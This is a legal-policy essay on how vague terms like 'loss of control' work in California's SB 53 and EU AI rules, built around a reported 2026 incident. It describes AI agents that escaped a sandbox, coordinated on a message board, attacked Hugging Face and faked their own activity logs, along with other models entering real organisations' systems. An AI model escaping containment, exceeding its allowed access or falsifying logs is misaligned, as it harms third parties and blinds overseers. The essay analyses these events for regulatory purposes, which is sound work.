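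The same drift could affect the published parts of a frontier AI framework. If one developer defines loss of control narrowly and the Attorney General does nothing, other developers' lawyers can cite that definition. Competitors don't normally learn about unreported incidents, so the drift in reporting would happen mostly inside each company, where last year's decision not to report becomes the precedent for this year's. Regulators can resist this drift by stating publicly that their silence is not approval, as American tax and securities officials have sometimes done.

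### Two laboratory experiments

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) tested the theory in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*. They asked participants to choose a level of an activity and varied how unpredictable the permitted limit was. As unpredictability increased, participants first did less of the activity than was socially best, then more, much as Craswell and Calfee had predicted. But the excessive caution appeared only when the limit varied slightly. Greater variation gradually made compliant choices less common, and even minimal variation made individuals behave erratically.

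This result supports both halves of the theory, but it gives less support to the argument that vague wording is useful because it makes firms cautious, since uncertainty produced caution only within a narrow range. A legislature would have to keep uncertainty within that range without knowing where it ends, and each developer might perceive the uncertainty differently.

Vague wording leaves people without guidance on what to do, as well as uncertain about where a limit lies. *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017) examined the lack of guidance through an experiment in which people edited a document under either general or detailed instructions. The researchers also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether someone would review the work, for eight combinations in all. Because participants could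 make many kinds of edits, the researchers could measure compliance with the instructions separately from the quality of the work.

Boussalis and colleagues mainly found that detailed instructions improved performance, even beyond what the instructions required. They had expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance at the expense of performance and trust. The result counts against the common worry that people who receive a list will do only what is on it. The researchers limit the finding to tasks in which people need information and guidance, such as editing.

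Frontier developers probably need such guidance more on which incidents to report to the state than on technical safeguards, so the finding adds to the case for specific reporting duties.

### Creative compliance

Precise rules encourage a different kind of evasion, in which companies obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), by the socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, calls this "creative compliance". For example, American accounting rules long required a company to treat a lease as a purchase, and show the debt on its balance sheet, if the present value of the payments came to at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies designed leases that came to 89%.

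A firm engaged in creative compliance needs the rule to be clear, because otherwise it could not be confident that 89% was safe. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that vagueness invites minimal effort. xAI's policy in the previous section may illustrate this, since the company set a limit of 50% on lying and later released a model that scored 49%. That score alone doesn't show that xAI adjusted the model to pass, but xAI knew from the limit exactly how low the score had to be.

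There is good evidence that accountants and managers exploit both precise and imprecise wording, but in different ways. *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports 515 occasions on which 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported earnings. Managers tended to design transactions around an accounting standard when it was precise, and to rely on convenient judgments without redesigning anything when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way.

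The study relies on auditors' memories and leaves out any manipulation they failed to notice. Even so, it suggests that neither precise nor imprecise wording solves the problem. Under a precise standard, a manager may have to pay to redesign a transaction but can then show the auditor that it passes the test. An imprecise standard saves the manager that cost, but the auditor has to accept a judgment.

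Experimental evidence from accounting suggests that less precise wording restrains firms more. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced financial executives to decide how a company should report a lease. They reported less aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made their reporting less aggressive under the more precise standard but made little difference under the less precise one.

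These executives' behaviour suggests that vagueness alone does not lead to minimal effort. One likely reason is that outsiders examine company accounts. An executive who interprets an imprecise standard conveniently has to defend that reading to auditors, and perhaps later to a regulator or to shareholders in court, whereas one who meets a numerical test can point to the number. An imprecise standard thus seems to restrain people only when they expect a sceptical reader to check their judgement, and a developer that keeps an incident to itself does not expect one.

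McBarnet and Whelan also doubted that broad principles would end creative compliance, because firms dislike the uncertainty and press officials for more specific guidance, which they can then design around. The lobbying that Baker and Raskolnikov describe could have the same result, even when firms sincerely want clarity.

### What happened to privacy policies

Data-protection law offers a comparison closer to AI regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to tell people how they use personal data. It lists fairly precisely what they must disclose, but it also sets the vague requirement that they use clear and plain language. Each company must meet both duties in the same document.

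*Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) analysed a large sample of German companies' privacy policies from before and after the law took effect. The companies disclosed considerably more information, but their policies did not become easier to read. A follow-up, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2025), compared companies across German states. Each state has its own data-protection authority, and all enforce the same rules, but some have much more money than others. Policies became less readable on average, but companies complied better with the readability requirement where regulators were better funded.

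That last result suggests that vagueness reduced compliance largely by making the duty hard to enforce. An official can quickly check whether a policy mentions how long a company keeps data. Arguing that the policy is too hard to understand takes longer and may fail. Ganglmair and colleagues found that larger regulatory budgets improved readability but had no effect on disclosure, as one would expect if regulators already had enough money to enforce the disclosure duty.

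The comparison is imperfect because the two duties conflict. A company that adds ten required disclosures will probably make its policy harder to read even if it tries to write clearly. This could explain some of the average decline, but it doesn't easily explain why companies did better under well-funded authorities.

Other companies have used vague wording despite a duty to be specific. The GDPR requires them to collect data only for specified and explicit purposes, but *Strategic Indeterminacy and Online Privacy Policies*, a linguistic study of 350 policies, found that a considerable number described those purposes in strategically vague terms. Frontier developers similarly qualify their safety commitments with phrases like "where appropriate and practicable".

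Under SB 53, California can easily see whether a developer has published a framework, just as German officials can see whether a policy contains a required statement. But the state cannot easily tell whether a developer has interpreted "loss of control" too narrowly, so the minimal compliance claim is more likely to hold for the contents of a framework and for unreported incidents than for the duty to publish.

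### Reputation and a single report

To fit frontier developers, the economic model must account for what they stand to lose besides fines and treat deciding whether to report an incident separately from choosing a level of care.

Reputation could make the true penalty much larger than the statutory one. If a developer would pay a fine of 1 but lose another 19 in contracts and public trust, the relevant penalty is 20, and moderate uncertainty may make it overcomply. The reputational loss occurs only if customers and the public learn of the violation. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that companies in China certified to international management standards did not always follow them thoroughly. The companies chose how thoroughly to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked and what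 sanctions the companies expected from them.

A developer either reports an incident or does not, so it cannot add a small safety margin as it can when deciding how much to spend on care. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court would call an incident a loss of control, a 20% chance that the state would learn of it if the developer did not report it, and a penalty of 20, including damage to reputation. Staying silent has an expected loss of 2. If reporting costs only 0.1 in staff time, the developer is better off reporting. But if the report would also cause bad publicity worth 3, the developer is better off staying silent. Concern for reputation can therefore either encourage or discourage reporting.

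A definition that clearly covered the incident would raise the expected cost of silence to 4, enough to make the developer report it. The developer would not report if the definition clearly excluded the incident, because that cost would fall to zero. Vagueness therefore produces some reports that a narrow definition would not, but misses some that a broad definition would produce. Banks that report harmless transactions to avoid large fines are an extreme case of the first effect.

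Large companies usually have shareholders who can spread their risks, so economists tend to assume that these companies care only about average outcomes. The people who decide whether to report may be more cautious, since they could lose their jobs over one bad decision. Calfee and Craswell showed that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to overcomply. But a manager might be more afraid of reporting an embarrassing incident than of the small chance that the state will discover it.

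The model also assumes that the court's standard does not depend on what firms do. That is reasonable for a single driver, but four or five developers could together set the industry practice that a court uses to judge them all. A developer that reads "loss of control" broadly could therefore raise the standard for its competitors, which gives them a reason to discourage broad readings.

Developers may take more care over documents than over incidents because documents face more public scrutiny. Raskolnikov reports that when companies carry out mergers the tax authority is certain to examine, they typically want advice that their position has at least a 65% chance of succeeding. Outside groups examine frontier AI frameworks almost as soon as developers publish them. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 relying on a disputed reading of its own published policy. A developer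 deciding in private whether a malfunction was a loss of control has even less reason to choose the cautious reading.

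## Which incidents must be reported

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 had not required a report. The requirement of death or bodily injury, a much clearer part of the act, did more to exclude the case than the undefined phrase "loss of control".

### Four kinds of incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report any event that fits one of four kinds of critical safety incident. The table lists the elements of each kind, based on the statutory text in AGORA.

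| Event | Who or what acts | Harm required | Link between event and harm | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal | Anyone, possibly including the model | Death or bodily injury | The event "results in" the harm | Any |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | A frontier model doing one of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk | On the most natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The harm results from the risk materialising | Any |
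| Loss of control of a frontier model | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | The loss of control causes the harm | Any, including tests |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | A frontier model | None, but the model's behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour |

The clause on model weights requires a developer to report a theft to the state only once it has led to an injury, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service and the model is the most capable in the world.

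The clause on catastrophic risk refers only to "harm" resulting from the risk, so it is unclear whether the harm must reach the clause's numerical thresholds. Suppose a model could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage through cyberattacks, and it carries out one that causes $2 million of damage. A court would probably require the full billion, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss has not really materialised until someone loses that much. However, one could argue that the risk has already materialised and caused some harm.

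The injury requirement in the loss-of-control clause also raises a question of causation. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described a cyberattack that had just forced a California city to shut down its computer systems, including its 911 service. If a model outside its developer's control carried out a similar attack and someone died waiting for an ambulance, the developer might not know about the death. If it did, it would have to decide whether the loss of control was the cause.

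The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It applies only if the model deceives its own developer, so deceiving a user is not enough.

### Deadlines and the first decision

A developer usually has 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

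The 24-hour duty seems designed to prevent injuries, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A model that has escaped its operators and is about to hurt someone does not meet the loss-of-control clause until the injury occurs. Unless the deception clause applies, the urgent warning may therefore come too late to prevent the first injury.

The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Its report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and why the incident qualifies. The developer can amend the report later, so it need not complete its investigation before filing. If it decides that an event doesn't qualify, the reporting provisions don't require it to record its reasons.

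Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same Cal OES online portal as developers. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no guidance on what "loss of control" means.

### The events of July 2026

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

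The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

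METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published more details in late August from an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

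OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs from its own tests, where it found three cases of models entering the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described them at the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The models reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because an outside company running the test had left a connection open by mistake, although their instructions said they had no internet access. The organisations they entered had names very similar to those of the test's fictional targets. At least one of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have encouraged but not required Anthropic to report that model's actions.

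Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another case, from May, in which autonomous agents took over a German website.

### What the state said

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked at the August hearing whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, did not answer directly, but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold". In his opening statement, Snow had said the public knew of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, not because any existing law required a report.

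Snow did not explain which threshold he meant, but he referred to Bauer-Kahan's earlier statement to the hearing that a loss of control counted under SB 53 only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. That is a mistake, because those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the loss-of-control clause requires only one bodily injury. The mistake does not affect the Hugging Face case, since no injury has come to light, but it would matter in a case with one victim.

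After Snow's answer, Bauer-Kahan summarised the requirements again and mentioned the thresholds for computing power and revenue. Of the two, only the computing power threshold affects incident reports. If OpenAI trained the models in the test with 10^26 operations or fewer, it had no duty to report incidents involving them, whatever harm they caused. OpenAI publishes a framework under SB 53, which suggests that it has at least one frontier model, but this doesn't show that the models in the test were above the threshold.

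The office gave a broader explanation in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the act.

Neither official mentioned the deception clause. The Assembly's background paper also left it out, describing the reporting duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The state may have privately decided that the clause did not apply, but it has not publicly explained any such decision.

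### The injury requirement and the vague phrase

One way to find out which words excluded the Hugging Face case is to change one part of the loss-of-control clause at a time.

If the legislature had kept the injury requirement but defined "loss of control" broadly, as any occasion when a model does something its operators neither want nor notice, the attack would clearly have been a loss of control. OpenAI would still not have had to report it under that clause, because the attack injured nobody.

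If the legislature had removed the injury requirement but left "loss of control" undefined, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, since its models spent days attacking another company without its knowledge. The Attorney General's complaint refers to OpenAI's "loss of control". The Code's definition gives the same result because it requires people to be able to "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the models at any time, but it did not know that it needed to.

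OpenAI could have disputed this. Its representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not classify the incident before the company finished its investigation. He said the relevant factors included whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. The first factor helps OpenAI because the models were still trying to do well on the test, but the second does not help it much because the models had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

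The case therefore fell outside the loss-of-control clause because of the injury requirement, not because the phrase is vague. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, the models used a connection that people had left open for them, and the company failed to notice what they were doing. Without the injury requirement, Anthropic could reasonably argue that it had made a mistake in setting up a test and had never lost control of a model, so a definition of loss of control would matter much more.

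The attack also fell outside two of the remaining clauses because it did not meet their definite requirements. The clause on model weights also requires an injury, and the public accounts do not describe the theft of a frontier model's weights. The clause on catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks, but this one caused far less than a billion dollars of damage.

### The deception clause

The deception clause is harder to rule out because it requires no injury or damage. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the clause's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found some uncertainty about each.

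Early public accounts left it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The models had got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every available means of completing the task. The accounts did not say whether the models had tried to hide what they had done. The investigation published in August provides better evidence of deception, because it found that the agents had faked some of their logs. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", but the Code's definition of deception includes behaviour that evades oversight in pursuit of a goal, and faking a log seems to fit.

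The deception must also be a means of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. Escaping through a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone, so the escape alone may not be enough. A false log could easily subvert monitoring if OpenAI relied on it to track the agents' actions.

SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, pointing out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, and apparently not to see whether the models would attack a real company. Their reading is closer to the text. It also explains the exception, which spares developers from reporting every experiment in which they deliberately try to make a model deceive them.

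A developer could exploit the exception, however, by describing the purpose of its tests broadly. If it said a test was meant to reveal anything a model might do without safeguards, almost any deception during the test could count as behaviour the test was designed to elicit.

Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to satisfy was that the model's behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the danger somewhat. This attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less harm than an event that might kill more than 50 people.

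But the clause requires only increased risk, not a catastrophe. The models had just carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Lindsay told the hearing that the incident was a real-world example of AI's ability to carry out an entire cyberattack autonomously. Snow called the July incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising the live systems of uninvolved businesses. If both statements are right, it is hard to be confident that the attack revealed no material increase in risk.

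On the evidence available by September, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the deception clause did not apply, but the state had a better argument that it did. The case against Anthropic is much weaker because its models acted on false information about their own internet access and, according to the company, deceived nobody.

The 15-day reporting deadline also depends on when OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident. If it did so by July 21, it had to report by August 5. If it learned about the faked logs only during the later investigation, the 15 days may have started then. According to Arnold and Llerena, a more basic problem is that SB 53 requires the developer to judge questions like deception and increased risk before the state receives anything, even though incident reports are supposed to give the state the information it needs to judge them.

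### How harm became a condition

The injury requirements were at least partly a political compromise. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis dated September 11, 2025, lists changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others removed mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

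The analysis does not identify which categories the change affected. The clauses on model weights and loss of control are the most likely, since only they now require death or bodily injury. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments followed intensive work with interested groups and the governor's administration, according to a CalMatters transcript. Two trade groups opposed the bill, and three other business organisations opposed it unless amended.

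The order of the amendments may explain the odd 24-hour duty. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an amendment that added the duty to report imminent threats. At that stage, some categories of incident apparently did not require harm, so a developer could have had to warn the authorities before anyone was hurt. Legislators later narrowed those categories but kept the 24-hour duty, so it now applies in far fewer cases.

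Legislators were willing to negotiate over which incidents counted, so they probably didn't leave "loss of control" undefined for lack of interest in the reporting duty. The injury requirement may have made a definition seem less urgent, because businesses have less reason to worry about a vague phrase that applies only when someone gets hurt. The analysis doesn't say that anyone reasoned this way.

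Wiener thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also have required annual third-party audits, which might have revealed problems in OpenAI's test environment before July.

The narrower duty does keep trivial reports away from the state, but the state could handle more reports. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. Even if each had required a short report, an office could read them all. Consumer-product law goes further and requires companies to report some hazards before they injure anyone. OpenAI itself now wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

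### The same events under European law

The EU's Code would very probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. It requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough. If OpenAI knew of its model's involvement by July 21, its first report was due by July 26.

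The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, and covers versions with few or no safeguards. OpenAI would therefore not have been exempt from the duty to report on the grounds that one model was unreleased or that it had switched off the safety filters. Anthropic's three cases probably qualify as well, unless the breaches were too minor to be "serious", a word open to some interpretation.

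The AI Act itself is less clear. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Cyberattacks are not on that list, and the Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that a cyberattack without one of the listed outcomes is not a serious incident, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting it. This argument is not very convincing, because the Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches would then rarely apply. By its own terms, the Code should also be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But a company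 that has not signed the Code could rely on the narrower definition alone. Whether it had to report would then depend on details such as the value of any stolen data and whether the data included personal information.

The Code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to report each one separately, but it must consider near misses when it identifies risks and include relevant patterns of them in its serious incident reports. It may also have to reassess its whole framework after a near miss, even one involving a similar model from another developer.

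That last provision resembles what Anthropic did in July, when it searched its own logs because of an accident at OpenAI and found three incidents it might otherwise have missed. SB 53 has no comparable duty to investigate after a competitor's accident.

European reports must also contain much more than the short statement California requires. The Code calls for a description of the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena list questions they thought the public needed answered about the Hugging Face attack, such as how OpenAI detected it and whether there were earlier warnings. A full European report should answer many of these questions, but a California report could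 be complete while answering almost none of them.

### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed which events developers had to report. Neither was in force in July 2026, and Arnold and Llerena note that both define a critical safety incident in the same way as SB 53.

Their 72-hour deadline could still matter when deception is suspected, because it runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that finds a suspicious log could not wait for proof that a model had faked it, though it might try to wait in California.

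| Law | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Excluded by the clauses that require harm; arguably covered by the deception clause | Almost certainly not reportable | 15 days from discovery |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| The Code | Very probably reportable as a cyberattack | Probably reportable if the breaches were serious | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
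| The AI Act's definition alone | Depends on harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Depends on the same things | Without undue delay |

### Whether anyone filed a report

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their incidents, but nobody has confirmed that either company filed a critical safety incident report in California. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That could mean anything from a phone call to a formal report. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that the Attorney General later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

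California exempts these incident reports from its public-records law, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office, so a company could file a report in either place without the public knowing. Snow said that after the July incidents his office had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties and begun writing procedures for handling reports, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect.

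From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

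## How regulators and courts settle the meaning

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over incidents that the two sides describe differently. The state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its AI agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the problem "misalignment". The wording could matter later because SB 53 requires developers to report some losses of control but never uses the word "misalignment".

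Officials and judges can give an undefined term its content in five main ways, and the EU and California have different versions of each.

| Route | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The European Commission publishes guidelines on the AI Act | The Office of Emergency Services can brief developers; the attorney general can give formal opinions to legislators and officials |
| Binding rules | The Commission can change the computing threshold and can give a code of practice general validity | The Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal reporting rules; most other changes need a new statute |
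| Information requests | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses | The attorney general can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them |
| Settlements | The Commission can make a company's promises binding | A court can enter a judgment that both sides have agreed |
| Judgments | The EU's courts review the Commission's decisions | State courts decide the cases that the attorney general brings |

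### Reading the Code by its purpose

Under one of the Code's opening recitals, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The recital gives the rapid pace of AI development as a reason to interpret commitments by their purpose. Fuller thought judges interpret rules this way in any case.

The clause helps interpret the word "reliably" in the Code's definition of loss of control. The Code's purpose favours studying a model that obeys nine out of ten shutdown commands, though a company might argue that it can shut the model down reliably, because a risk assessment is supposed to identify the failures. It also favours studying cases where operators could switch a model off but are afraid to.

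Purpose is less useful for deciding how much a company must do. One more test would nearly always reveal something about a risk, so the clause alone doesn't establish when a company can stop testing. Under another recital, effort should be proportionate to the risk. If the AI Office cited purpose to demand more in a dispute, the company could cite proportionality to justify doing less.

Signatories also agree to read the Code in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the AI Act. The Office could therefore settle the meaning of an unclear term by publishing guidance, without reopening negotiations. The Commission did this for a different term in July 2025, when it issued guidelines on companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into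 the original. SB 53 sets no comparable threshold for "substantially modified". The Commission's guidelines do not bind judges, however, and only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

The Code is not a complete safe harbour. A signatory could carry out every measure in it and still lose a case, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must show that it complies by other adequate means. The AI Act gives more protection to companies that follow a harmonised European technical standard, because the Commission must presume that they comply with the duties the standard covers.

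### What the AI Office has been able to do since August 2026

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but the proposal did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

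The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require a company to hand over documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, which may include access to its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties.

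The Office also receives material before any investigation begins. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. At least once a year, they must also assess how well they have followed those frameworks, including any lapses and the reasons for them. An official comparing several frameworks could notice that one company interprets "reliably" much more narrowly than the others. California's officials may see less, because *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though the developer must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

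These powers were four months old in early December 2026. Cases under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives the Commission similar powers over online platforms, suggest how long an interpretation may take. The Commission opened its first formal case under that act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. It settled a case against TikTok in 105 days. TikTok promised to withdraw a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, and the Commission made the promise binding. Because the case was settled, no judge had to decide whether the scheme was unlawful.

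The AI Act allows the same kind of settlement. A company worried that the Commission will find its model poses an unacceptable risk of loss of control could offer extra safeguards, and the Commission could accept them and close the case. That might make the model safer, but it would leave other developers unsure when such a risk counts as unacceptable.

### California's few ways to define a term in advance

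California has less power to settle the meaning of "loss of control" before a dispute arises. SB 53's reporting provisions let the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to designate federal reporting rules that a developer may follow instead. They do not mention regulations that define a critical safety incident.

California law generally bars state agencies from enforcing general interpretations that they did not adopt through public rulemaking. For that reason, the state's Supreme Court gave no weight to a labour agency's written policy on overtime in *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996). The Office of Emergency Services can explain the reporting duty to developers, as it did after July, but a developer could challenge a definition that the office posted on its website and treated as binding without rulemaking.

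A state legislator could ask the attorney general for a formal opinion on what "loss of control" means. Courts usually take such opinions seriously but need not follow them. The attorney general's office generally declines to give one on an issue already in litigation.

The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, in consultation with academics, companies and the open-source community. The review does not cover the risk terms, so it cannot clarify them, even though the state has learned far more about catastrophic risk and loss of control in the past year. Similarly, the European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without new legislation, but not the definition of systemic risk.

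### Asking for facts instead of losses of control

State officials began demanding information soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states wrote to the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena for documents.

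Alabama's subpoena asked OpenAI about specific kinds of incidents, so it didn't need to define "loss of control". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* explains that its sixteen requests relied on a single consumer-protection statute. One request covered any incident in which an OpenAI model had identified or used credentials on a public service, and another covered any unauthorised intrusion by a model into a computer. OpenAI could answer both without deciding whether it had lost control of anything. If Alabama had asked for a list of every loss of control, the company could have applied its own definition and left out the incidents that didn't fit.

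California followed at the end of September with a subpoena to OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, alongside broader monitoring of whether AI companies were obeying California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says the state wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed. It also notes reports that a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

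The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI supplied some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and that the state seemed to be singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

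The inquiry produced OpenAI's alleged admission of more than 80 losses of control during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI used the words "lost control" or the state's lawyers applied them to what the company calls misalignment. If OpenAI used them, it will find it harder to argue for a narrow definition in a future case under SB 53. If the lawyers chose them, the figure is better evidence of how the state interprets the term than of how OpenAI does.

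The complaint also uses "loss of control" inconsistently. In one passage, the phrase covers agents that misbehaved during tests. In another, the state quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Those employees plainly did not mean an event that happened 80 times in testing without ending in catastrophe.

### Suing under older and vaguer laws

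The complaint's caption names two broad legal grounds, neither of which depends on the meaning of "loss of control". California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's Supreme Court explained in 1972 that the legislature wrote the law broadly so that courts could deal with unforeseen schemes. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and lets the state ask a court to end the danger.

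The Unfair Competition Law could also bring the state more money in penalties. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts may count many violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled users and the public about its safeguards, so the total penalty could depend more on how a court counts those statements than on the maximum for each one.

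A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so a violation of SB 53 could still support an unfair competition claim. But the state does not need to show a violation, because it can argue that testing dangerous models without proper oversight was unfair whether or not anyone had lost control in SB 53's sense.

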